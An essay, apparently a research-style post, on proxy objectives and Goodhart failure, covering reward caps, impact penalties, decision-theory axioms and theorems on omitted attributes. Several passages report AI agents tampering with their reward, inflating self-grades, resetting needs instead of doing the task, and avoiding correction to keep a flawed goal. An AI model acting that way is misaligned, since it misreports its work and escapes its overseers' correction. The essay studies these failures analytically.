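So far this looks like what Isnasene had in mind, since the reward goes as high as it can and nothing outside the agent has to change. But the reward has a ceiling. In Ring and Orseau's model the ceiling is 1. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a software demonstration in which the agent can replace its reward with the largest number feasible in the programming language, about 10¹⁶. More memory would raise the ceiling but not remove it. A memory of k bits has 2ᵏ possible states, so however V interprets them, one of them has the highest value. For V to grow without limit, the memory must too, and memory takes up matter. (With ordinary binary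 numbers, ten more bits multiply the ceiling by about a thousand, so V could become absurdly large before anyone noticed the extra hardware.)

A more serious objection is that an agent has reason to protect its counter. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent cannot learn from any observation whether the reward stands for something good in the world or is itself the thing to pursue. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains this with a box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera that shows the number to the agent. The agent can test what its reward depends on by putting a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent sets out to keep a 1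 in front of the camera forever.

An agent can show the camera a 1 with just a piece of paper, but guaranteeing that the camera will always see a 1 is much harder. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and the agent can always reduce the risk by spending more energy. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending E units of energy leaves a probability of 1/(1 + E) that the camera eventually fails. The probability of success is 0.9 for 9 units, 0.99 for 99 and 0.999 for 999. Each improvement is smaller than the last, but an agent that values nothing else has no better use for the energy. The paper concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave people without the energy they need to survive.

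If that is right, reward counters are nearly the opposite of what Isnasene described, because the proxy never exceeds 1 while the observed world changes more and more. In a related result, Ring and Orseau found that once the environment can overwrite the agent's code, the best reward-seeking agent behaves, under reasonable conditions, exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

The argument depends on how the agent plans. An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes has little reason to build a fortress, though Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about such short-sighted designs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also says that stable wireheading might require control over all existing infrastructure, but describes an agent that would probably not try to gain that control. This agent keeps several plausible models of where its reward comes from,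 and judges each plan by the model in which the plan does worst. In one of those models the reward is the operators' satisfaction, so seizing the camera scores badly. This works only if the agent considers that model.

Simple forms of wireheading already occur in language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the grade each model gave its own answer as its reward. When one of them wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure instead. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when they determined it.

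The models had little reason to do anything else. If one action always earns the full reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, the agent gives up at least 1 − r in reward with each honest action. Africa and Ting prove that this holds however much the agent discounts future rewards. A model can inflate its grades without abandoning the task, though. The other model kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while overstating its grades.

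An agent can fail to learn its task even when the reward it can gain from tampering is capped. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested agents that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for the task, they received a reward for relieving three needs that grew over time. At each step, this reward was the level of need before the step minus the level after it. The total was therefore the starting level minus the final level, and could not exceed the starting level, 0.75. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs at once. Without this action, the agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, but with it they did so in only 2.

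This happened even though, on each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some solution earned more total reward than 0.75, the most an agent could earn without solving the task. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy reset the needs once or twice and still reached the goal. The problem was therefore the policy that the learning algorithm found, not the location of the proxy's maximum. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents solved the task in every run. A ceiling on V may therefore remove the advantage of tampering without preventing an agent from learning to do it.

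Another remedy is to change what V refers to. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that judge every imagined future by their current reward function, so they gain nothing by rewriting it later. These agents can differ in whether they plan for changes to that function. Suppose the program on the grid initially rewards rocks by mistake, and a user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. For both agents, V now depends on what happens to the rocks and diamonds rather than on a stored number, so neither can raise V by inflating that number while the world stays the same.

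### Thresholds and satisficing

A designer can also give the agent a target it can fully meet. For example, V could be the number of paperclips the agent has made, capped at ten. Because of the cap, this proxy doesn't meet Isnasene's condition, but making ten paperclips would hardly disturb the world.

V is also 10 when the agent has turned the whole planet into paperclips. The agent has no reason to prefer one outcome to the other, so the pair isn't safe under the strict definition. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to do more than is needed. If it is 99% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it can raise the expected value of V by counting them again or by making a few thousand spares.

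*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post, contrasts this with an agent that stops at a given level of expected utility. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, the agent stops once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it doesn't need to recount them. But it could still reach the target by drastic means. For example, an agent that can rewrite itself may become a maximiser, because a maximiser will also reach the target.

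A bounded proxy with no threshold gives the agent no point at which to stop. If n is the number of paperclips and V = n/(n + 1), another paperclip always raises V, though V never reaches 1. When outcomes are certain, the agent behaves exactly as it would if V were n.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) replaces the single number with several measures and a bounded target region for them, such as 9 to 11 deliveries using 2 to 3 litres of fuel (an invented example). Its agents look for plans whose expected totals fall inside the region, then choose among those plans using further performance and safety criteria. Since there is no V to maximise, Goodhart failure as defined here can't occur. Harm is still possible if the measures omit something important, and whether it happens then depends largely on the further criteria.

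### Penalties for changing the world

The most direct way to keep the world nearly unchanged is to penalise the agent for changing it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose goals of the form V = T − μR, where T scores the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They want T to be bounded and a near-maximum score to be fairly easy to reach, because otherwise the agent may accept an enormous impact in return for an enormous gain.

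Suppose T is the number of paperclips, every thousand paperclips add 1 to R, and μ = 1. Then each paperclip raises V by 0.999, and the agent never stops making them. If we instead cap T at 10, V is 9.99 with ten paperclips and −990 with a million, so the agent stops at ten.

R is never negative, so V can't exceed T, and any limit on T also limits V. The proposal thus keeps the observed world nearly unchanged by limiting how high the proxy can go. Removing the limit on T would produce Isnasene's kind of proxy only if T could itself grow without limit in a nearly unchanged world, which would require T to have a hidden variable or a point where it goes to infinity.

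All of this assumes that we can measure how much the world has changed. But every action an agent takes physically changes the whole future, if only by moving particles around. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the agent runs with the world in which it never switched on because a noisy wire failed to carry the signal. They suggest describing both worlds with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the agent makes to the probability of any one combination of values.

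An advantage of using probabilities is that unpredictable side effects don't count. If an agent makes breakfast for a fickle voter who then swings a very close election, the consequences may be large, but the impact counts as low because nobody could have foreseen them.

This R has weaknesses. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the largest possible penalty is μ, and any larger gain in T would outweigh it. An agent could also transform the world without changing any single probability much, by spreading its effects evenly over a vast number of combinations. Armstrong and Levinstein mention softer versions of the measure and several alternatives, but do not settle on one.

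Choosing μ is also difficult. The obvious method is to start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it gradually until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can do nothing (T = 0, R = 0), do a modest job (T = 4, R = 5) or take over the world (T = 10, R = 10). Taking over beats both alternatives once μ falls below 1, while the modest job beats doing nothing only when μ is below 0.8, so the agent never chooses the modest job.

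If the modest job scores T = 9 with R = 1, the agent chooses it for every μ between 1/9 and 9. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein want a nearly perfect score to be easy to reach. Even so, there may be no safe setting if people can tell that the agent has acted, since news of what it did could affect economic policy or the development of AI. (A proposition about worlds with limited resources covers a simpler rule, which holds everything the proxy leaves out at its existing level.)

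### Testing Isnasene's condition

Goodhart failure can still occur when V grows without limit while the observed world barely changes. U may fall sharply after a small change. The death of one animal is a small event by most measures, but a far greater loss if the animal was the last of its species. U may also depend on things that nobody observes. Suppose V is the amount of waste an agent has pumped underground, and the waste poisons groundwater that nobody tests. V can rise for years while the observed world looks the same and U falls.

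The condition isn't necessary either, as the mirror utility showed. Even unlimited growth isn't needed, since V = x is safe for U = 2x + y when the two goods share a pool of 20. Isnasene's remark about discontinuities, however, is correct for proxies that depend only on an observed world confined to a compact region.

When outcomes are certain, we also can't tell which agents are safe by requiring V to become "arbitrarily large". Only V's ranking of outcomes matters then, which is why maximising log(U) was equivalent to maximising U. Replacing V with arctan(V) preserves the ranking, because arctan always increases, but keeps the proxy below π/2, which is about 1.5708. A value of 1,000 becomes about 1.5698, and 1,000,000 becomes about 1.570795. The agent does exactly what it did before, even though its proxy is now bounded.

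When outcomes are uncertain, an agent's choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. An agent that maximises the expected value of V prefers an even chance of 0 or 1,000,000 to a certain 1,000, because the gamble is worth 500,000 on average. An agent that maximises the expected value of arctan(V) chooses the certain 1,000, because it is worth about 1.57 and the gamble is worth about 0.785.

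The discontinuity in V = 1/|x − 2| is also unnecessary. The proxy −|x − 2| is continuous, has a maximum of 0 at x = 2, and ranks all other values of x in the same order as V. Maximising either proxy moves the agent towards x = 2, so both have the same effect on any continuous U.

Whether the pair is safe depends on the value of U in states where V is close to its highest attainable value, or arbitrarily large if V has no upper limit. For each level c below that highest value (or any level if V has no upper limit), the worst case is the lowest U among all attainable states where V is at least c, or the limit that U approaches if there is no lowest value. Raising c can only rule out states, so the worst case improves or stays the same. The pair is safe exactly when the worst case rises to at least the starting value of U, or gets arbitrarily close to it.

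In the example with a pool of 20, the states with V of at least 19 have x of at least 19 and y of at most 1. The lowest value of U = x + 2y among them is 19. It rises to 20 as the threshold c approaches 20, still below the starting value of 22. For U = 2x + y, the lowest value rises from 38 to 40, far above the starting value of 14. Replacing V with arctan(V) changes neither result, because the same states remain near the top.

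The one useful idea in Isnasene's condition is that limiting change in the world can limit the damage. Suppose that U depends only on the observed world and changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If every near-maximiser of V lies within a distance d of the starting state, maximising V can still reduce U, but by at most L × d, whether or not V is bounded. An impact penalty is meant to make d small, but it can't make L small or protect anything its variables don't track.

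## Why discontinuous utility functions are distrusted

Isnasene called the discontinuities "weird" but gave no argument against them. Decision theory offers some arguments, and others appear once an agent tries to maximise such a function. To judge them, we need to separate three properties that people often run together:

- Utility can jump between nearby outcomes, as when 49 marks fail an exam and 50 marks pass it.
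- An agent's preferences can violate the continuity axiom, which is a condition on how preferences respond to probabilities.
- Utility can be unbounded.

A utility function over exam results jumps at the pass mark but can still be bounded. V = x on the half-line is unbounded and has no jumps. The proxy V = 1/|x − 2|, set to zero at x = 2, is unbounded and also jumps. All three satisfy the continuity axiom, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

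### The continuity axiom

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the four conditions under which preferences among gambles amount to maximising the expected value of a utility function. One of them is continuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), continuity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then some probability p makes the agent indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.

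The other conditions are that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences don't go round in circles, and that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse the preference between them. If an agent satisfies all four, there is a real-valued function whose expected value it maximises. The converse also holds, so every agent that maximises the expected value of a real-valued function u satisfies the continuity axiom, however much u jumps. If C is better than A, the required probability is

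p = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(C) − u(A)).

Suppose a student assigns utility 0 to failing, 0.6 to passing and 1 to a distinction. Utility jumps by 0.6 between 49 and 50 marks, but the formula still gives p = 0.4, so a certain pass is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of failing and a 60% chance of a distinction. Similarly, for V = 1/|x − 2|, being at x = 2.1, where V is 10, is as good as a gamble with a 99% chance of x = 2 and a 1% chance of x = 2.001, where V is 1,000. An objection based on the axiom therefore doesn't apply to either function.

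Some people reject the continuity axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many think that no probability of death, however small, would be worth accepting for $10. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the very small chance of being killed by a car.

### Lexicographic preferences

An agent has a lexicographic preference if any gain in one good outweighs every amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its position only if the first letters are the same. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give the example of Maggie, who prefers going to the park to staying at home, but finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than either. She compares gambles by their chance of the aquarium, using the chance of the park only to break ties.

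Maggie violates the continuity axiom. She prefers the aquarium to the park, and the park to staying at home. She also prefers a gamble between home and the aquarium to the park if it gives her any chance of the aquarium, even one in a trillion. If it gives her no chance, she is certain to stay at home, so she prefers the park. No probability of the aquarium makes her indifferent between the gamble and the park.

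With only three outcomes, we can give Maggie a utility function for choices without uncertainty, such as 0 for home, 1 for the park and 2 for the aquarium. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that, even without uncertainty, no utility function can represent a lexicographic ranking of two goods when the amount of each can be any real number. Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Let x be the amount of the more important good and y the amount of the other, and suppose some function u represents the lexicographic ranking.

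1. For every x, having 2 units of y is better than having 1, so u(x, 2) is greater than u(x, 1). There is an interval on the number line between these two values.
2. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 1) is better than (x, 2), so u(x′, 1) is greater than u(x, 2). The interval for x′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for x.
3. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers). Since the intervals don't overlap, each real number x gets a rational number of its own.
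4. This is impossible, because we can arrange the rational numbers in a list but not the real numbers. So u doesn't exist.

The proof doesn't require u to be continuous, so allowing u to jump doesn't help. No real-valued function represents lexicographic preferences of this kind, so they can't be the functions Isnasene had in mind. To apply the definition of a safe pair to these preferences, we would have to restate it in terms of rankings instead of numbers.

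The difficulty disappears if we can list all the outcomes. For example, if x is a whole number and y is a whole number from 0 to 99, then u = 100x + y ranks outcomes that are certain in exactly the lexicographic order. But when outcomes are uncertain, an agent that maximises the expected value of u can choose differently from one with a true lexicographic preference. The first agent prefers one more unit of y to a 0.5% chance of one more unit of x, because that chance adds only 0.5 to the expected value of u, while the second takes the chance.

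### Trying to maximise a function with a spike

Suppose an agent has to maximise V = 1/|x − 2|. One complaint is that there is no best state, because whatever x the agent chooses, halving its distance from 2 would double V. Continuous functions can have the same problem, since V = x has no best state on the half-line. Russell and Isaacs also observe, in discussing other infinite cases, that if every available strategy would be beaten by another, an agent hardly seems at fault for choosing one that would be.

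Rounding is a more practical problem. Computers usually store numbers in 64 bits, and in that format the largest number below 2 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ away from it, where V is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. The next number up is 2, where V is zero, so a single rounding error can move an agent from the best number the computer can store to one with no value.

However, this is a disaster only as measured by V. If the true utility is U = x or U = 4 − x, the rounding error changes U by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The agent's erratic behaviour near x = 2 is a reason to avoid this proxy, but it doesn't make the pair unsafe.

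Another problem is that V can have an infinite expected value. Suppose the agent aims at 2 and is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.1 of it. It has a 90% chance of landing between 0.01 and 0.1 away, a 9% chance of landing between 0.001 and 0.01 away, and so on. Each band is ten times less likely than the one before, but V is ten times larger there, so every band adds the same amount, about 23, to the expected value. There are infinitely many bands, so the sum is infinite.

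Any policy that gives x a positive probability density around 2 also has an infinite expected value, so the agent has no reason to prefer precise control of x to imprecise control. It can't even rule out a policy with a 99% chance of destroying everything, as long as the other 1% is spread over a range around 2.

The proxy 1/√|x − 2| avoids this, although it has the same jump and is also unbounded. It is the square root of V, so it rises more slowly near 2:

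| Largest possible miss | Expected value of V | Expected value of √V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 2 |
| 0.1 | infinite | about 6.3 |
| 0.01 | infinite | 20 |

An agent maximising √V therefore prefers to aim accurately. Whether these policies can be compared depends on how fast the function grows near 2, since the discontinuity is the same in both columns.

Functions with jumps are also hard to learn from measurements. If we know that a function jumps once between 0 and 4, we can repeatedly test the middle of the range and keep the half that contains the jump. Twenty tests narrow its position to an interval about four millionths wide, but no finite number of tests will locate it exactly. If we don't know how many jumps there are, another one could always lie between two of our measurements. Measurements of V = 1/|x − 2| are misleading, because someone who measures it at a thousand random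 points will almost certainly miss x = 2 and will conclude from the values nearby that 2 is an excellent place to be.

But continuity alone wouldn't solve this problem, since a continuous function can have a very narrow spike between two measurements. A limit on steepness would solve it. If V changes by at most L per unit of x, and we measure it at two points a distance d apart, then V at any point between them differs from the nearer measurement by at most L × d/2.

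An agent may also neglect everything else to cross a threshold. Suppose an ambulance service scores 1 for every call it reaches within eight minutes and 0 for every other call. It has one spare ambulance, which could cut one patient's wait from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 50 seconds, or another patient's wait from 20 minutes to 10. Only the first option raises the score, so the service chooses it, even though it saves 20 seconds and the second would save 10 minutes.

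This is a good objection to a threshold in V that U doesn't share. If patients' chances of survival really did drop sharply at eight minutes, the service would be doing the right thing, and smoothing the proxy would make it worse.

Uncertainty also smooths the effect of a bounded jump. If arrival times vary uniformly by up to a minute either way, the probability of arriving within eight minutes falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the planned time increases from seven minutes to nine. Expected utility is then a continuous function of the plan, although the utility of the outcome still jumps. The service will still favour calls between seven and nine minutes, but a one-second change in the planned time now changes expected utility only slightly.

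### Unbounded utility and tiny probabilities

The infinite expected values above are a version of the St Petersburg paradox. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player flips a fair coin until it comes up heads and receives $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected payment, so the total is infinite.

Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values money linearly and owns a ticket for this gamble. The ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite amount of money. But it is certain to pay a finite amount, so it is worth less to Lin than anything better than every finite amount. Neither a finite nor an infinite price is therefore right for the ticket.

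Lin then sees an offer to exchange her ticket for one based on another coin, with $100 added. The trip to make the exchange costs $50, so the exchange would leave her $50 ahead, and she sets off. Just before the exchange, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done this whatever the other ticket had paid, so she could have known from the start that the trip would be wasted.

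Lin has violated what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if the possibilities are divided into cases that each have a positive probability, even infinitely many of them, and option B is at least as good as option A in every case, then B is at least as good overall. If B is also better in some case, it is better overall. Lin prefers her own ticket given any particular result for the other, but she prefers the other given any particular result for her own. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other. People who violate it will sometimes pay to avoid information, or reject the advice of a friend who shares their preferences and knows more.

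The proxy V = 1/|x − 2| allows this gamble. If x = 2 + 1/2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then V = 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Taking the square root of V doesn't prevent it, because using x = 2 + 1/4ⁿ with the same probabilities gives √V = 2ⁿ. √V has a finite expected value when the agent's errors are spread evenly, but not for every gamble.

An unbounded utility also violates the continuity axiom once we allow such gambles. Lin prefers any positive chance of a St Petersburg ticket, with nothing otherwise, to any finite sum, so no probability of getting the ticket makes her indifferent between that gamble and $1 for certain.

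Neth takes problems like Lin's as a reason to reject unbounded utility functions. Russell and Isaacs agree that a bounded utility function avoids these problems, but argue that it isn't the only way to do so. Maggie's preferences satisfy the Countable Sure Thing Principle even though they violate the continuity axiom. Russell and Isaacs see little reason to treat the usual ban on infinitely large differences in value as a requirement of rationality, and think its main advantage is simpler mathematics.

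Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that an agent satisfies the principle exactly when we can represent every outcome by a finite or infinite list of bounded numbers, and the agent compares gambles by the expected value of the first number, breaking ties by the second, and so on. Such an agent can value today's happiness infinitely more than tomorrow's, tomorrow's infinitely more than the next day's, and so on forever, but it can't have an endless series of goods that are each infinitely better than the last. This almost reverses the usual suspicion of discontinuity, since V = x on the half-line violates the principle and Maggie satisfies it.

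Russell and Isaacs say they are unsure what to think of this conclusion. One example that troubles them is a man called Methuselah, who would prefer any chance of extra life, however small, to a certain $1, as long as it offered enough extra years. His preferences seem perfectly reasonable, but they lead to the same problem as Lin's.

A separate problem concerns gambles with only two outcomes. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance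 in 10²¹ of living another day.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that it would give up any certain reward for a tiny chance, however small, of a large enough reward. It may be timid, meaning that it sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of a reward, however much larger the reward becomes. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

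An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility is unbounded. With no upper limit, for any certain reward and any probability p, there is another reward more than 1/p times as valuable, so a chance p of getting it has the higher expected value. Suppose an agent maximising V = 1/|x − 2| is at x = 2.001, where V is 1,000. It would trade this for a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending up less than 10⁻¹⁵ from 2, where V is over 10¹⁵, even if a failed gamble would leave it at exactly 2, where V is zero.

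Bounding the utility also has a drawback. An agent maximising arctan(V) has a utility of about 1.5698 at x = 2.001. Any gamble with a 0.1% chance of zero utility has an expected utility of at most 0.999 × π/2, or about 1.5692, so the agent will refuse it, however large the reward.

Beckstead and Thomas think timid theories are especially hard to accept when lives are at stake. Suppose we have a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. A new design saves 10,000, but if activated it has a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each design seems much better than the last, and the thousandth saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it malfunctions. A timid theory can still rank the original machine at least as high as the thousandth design. If value is bounded, the importance of helping people here might also depend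 on how many good things had already happened in distant galaxies. But Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness implausible too for many kinds of goods, so the case against unbounded utility isn't decisive.

Tiny probabilities are still a problem for Maggie. She would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a 1 in 10²¹ chance of going to the aquarium. Someone who gave staying alive the same priority over money would never cross the street for the $10 bill. Nearly everything we do changes the probability of death a little, so two options would rarely carry exactly the same risk, and money would almost never influence such a person's decisions. I think this is the most serious practical objection to lexicographic preferences.

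### Thresholds and priorities in ethics

Some philosophers nevertheless give certain goods this kind of priority. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls argues that a society in reasonably favourable conditions shouldn't give up equal basic liberties for any economic gain. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz have studied a weaker relation, in which some amount of one good is better than any amount of another. For example, a hundred years of excellent life might be better than any number of years barely worth living.

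This view commits us to a sharp boundary. Lives can be arranged in a series from excellent to barely worth living, with each level only slightly worse than the one above. If a long enough life at each level could match any length of life at the level just above, we could go down the series one step at a time and match a hundred excellent years with enough years of the worst life. We assumed this is impossible, so there must be two neighbouring levels where some amount of the better life exceeds any amount of the slightly worse one. A critic will think this boundary arbitrary, but a defender can answer that denying it would mean accepting that enough barely worthwhile life is better than a hundred excellent years.

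However, a continuous utility function can also give one good this kind of superiority. Let h be the amount of the better good and m the amount of the lesser one, both zero or more, and let U = h + m/(1 + m). The lesser good always contributes less than 1, so one unit of the better good is worth more than any amount of the lesser one. U is continuous, and an agent that maximises expected U satisfies the continuity axiom. For example, it prefers one unit of the lesser good, worth 0.5, to a 40% chance of one unit of the better good, worth 0.4. Rawls's priority is stricter, because it rules out even small sacrifices of liberty.

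Someone might want the benefits of lexicographic priorities without their treatment of tiny probabilities, as a proposal for AI systems shows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a utility function for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. Its five parts, in order of importance, are waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

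Nayebi calls this utility lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with finite weights. The weights differ enough that, in a single-round game, the agent's best policy is to wait for approval, whatever it could gain on the task by acting alone. Since the sum is a real number, the agent still satisfies the continuity axiom.

For example, if task utility lies between −1 and 1, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The first part, which has weight 10, is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts without approval. Failing to wait therefore lowers total utility by 20, while the task can change it by at most 2. With the other parts unchanged, a 5% risk of failing to wait lowers expected utility by 1, so taking that risk increases expected utility overall if it brings the largest possible task gain of 2. A true lexicographic preference would rule out that risk, however small.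 This trade-off doesn't arise in the one-round game, because the agent itself decides whether to wait.

Two of the five parts of Nayebi's utility function are step functions. The part for truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise, so one false sentence lowers the score as much as a thousand. Nayebi proves that if a system learns the five parts imperfectly, the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the error. This result assumes that the learned utility is close to the intended one in every case. If a function jumps from −1 to 1 as a continuous input changes, any continuous approximation must be wrong by at least 1 somewhere near the jump. But Nayebi's agent chooses among three moves and sends messages in a finite language, so there is no move between waiting and acting.

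### Which outcomes count as close

Whether a function is continuous depends on which inputs count as close to one another. Every function of a whole number is continuous, because different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so the only input within half a unit of 7 is 7 itself. If a post office's scales read only whole grams, the price of a letter is a continuous function of its measured weight, even though one extra gram can raise the price.

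If x can only be a multiple of 0.001, the proxy V = 1/|x − 2| becomes continuous and its highest value is 1,000, but it still drops from 1,000 to zero in one step when x reaches 2.

Even when x can take any value, a continuous proxy can be almost as troublesome. Let t be the distance between x and 2, and let V = t/(t² + ε²), where ε is one millionth:

| Distance t from x = 2 | 1/t, set to 0 at t = 0 | t/(t² + ε²) |
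|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new proxy is continuous and bounded. It has a best value, and every policy has a finite expected value, so it avoids the problems caused by unboundedness. But an agent at the best value still loses everything if it moves a millionth too far towards 2, and a thousand random measurements would almost certainly miss the drop.

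The difficulty of using a proxy depends on how much it can change within the agent's margin of error. If the agent can control x only to within 0.001, a single error can reduce the continuous proxy in the table by 500,000. A discontinuous function with small jumps, such as the price of posting a letter as its weight increases, would be much easier for the agent to work with.

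## Theorems about worlds with limited resources

Goodhart failure can occur even when every function in the model is continuous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showing that under certain conditions an agent maximising an incomplete proxy will reduce true utility without limit. A utility function and its proxy can therefore avoid this failure only if at least one of those conditions doesn't hold.

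A state of the world in their model is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring one attribute that people care about.

- True utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The cost function C is also continuous and increases with every attribute. A state is attainable only if C(s) is at most zero, so agents usually have to lower one attribute to keep raising another.
- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
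- The proxy V is continuous and increasing, but it depends on fewer than L attributes.

The agent moves continuously through attainable states so that V approaches its highest attainable value. This is the only assumption about the route. Isnasene's example with two goods fits this model, with C = x + y − 20 and a minimum of zero for each good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as V. With an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute, optimisation might go like this:

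| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Resources just used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| V at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

### Omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In the last row, both attributes missing from V are at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 shows that this always happens if the agent's path settles on some final state s*. The proof is by contradiction.

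1. Suppose an omitted attribute k is above its minimum at s*. Lower it by a small amount. The cost falls, because C increases with every attribute.
2. Use the spare resources to raise an attribute j that V does count. C is continuous, so a small enough increase keeps the cost within the limit.
3. V ignores k and increases with j, so the new state has a higher V than s*. But V was already at its highest attainable value at s*, which is a contradiction.

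The proof also covers most paths that never settle. If the attainable states form a compact region, such a path repeatedly returns close to states that maximise V, and the omitted attributes are at their minimum in all of those states.

The argument relies only on V increasing with the attributes it counts, so U doesn't need to depend on them. Neth points out that this extends the theorem to proxies chosen because of a correlation. If people care only about x, the agent maximises y, and x and y compete for resources, then x ends at its minimum no matter how closely the two were correlated in the past.

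An attribute falling to its minimum isn't necessarily a bad result. With U = 2x + y and V = x, reaching the best attainable state meant losing all of y.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage can be as large as you like. Neth calls the condition Compactness:

For every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set.

This set ignores the lower bounds bᵢ. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that either require more resources than are available or are worse than u.

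According to the theorem, Compactness holds if and only if, for every number u, every proxy of the kind described above, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that U ends at or below u whenever the minimum of k is below B. B can depend on u, the proxy and k.

Neth's earlier example, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, U = x + y and V = x, shows how B depends on u. If the lowest value y can take is b, the agent ends with y = b and x = log₂(20 − 2ᵇ). Any level of harm is possible, but only if b is low enough. For U to end at 4 or less, b must be at most about −0.26. The limit is about −4.32 for U to end at 0 or less, and about −104.32 for −100 or less.

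Compactness has this effect because a continuous V has a maximum on a compact set. For any u, there is therefore a best state for V among those with U of at least u. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum in that state, the agent can lower it slightly and raise an attribute that V counts, which makes V higher than in any state with U of at least u. Every state with V close enough to its highest attainable value must therefore have U below u.

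(The recommendation service doesn't fit Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an instance. A sum of squares isn't increasing for negative numbers, and a limit of 100 keeps U above −20 or equal to it, however low the minimums are.)

Which utilities and costs satisfy Compactness? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer with a quantity they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is the rate at which U rises with sᵢ, divided by the rate at which the cost rises with sᵢ. In other words, it is how much utility one more unit of resources would buy if the agent spent it on that attribute. Their Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee Compactness:

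- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the agent gets more of it, and eventually approaches zero.
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
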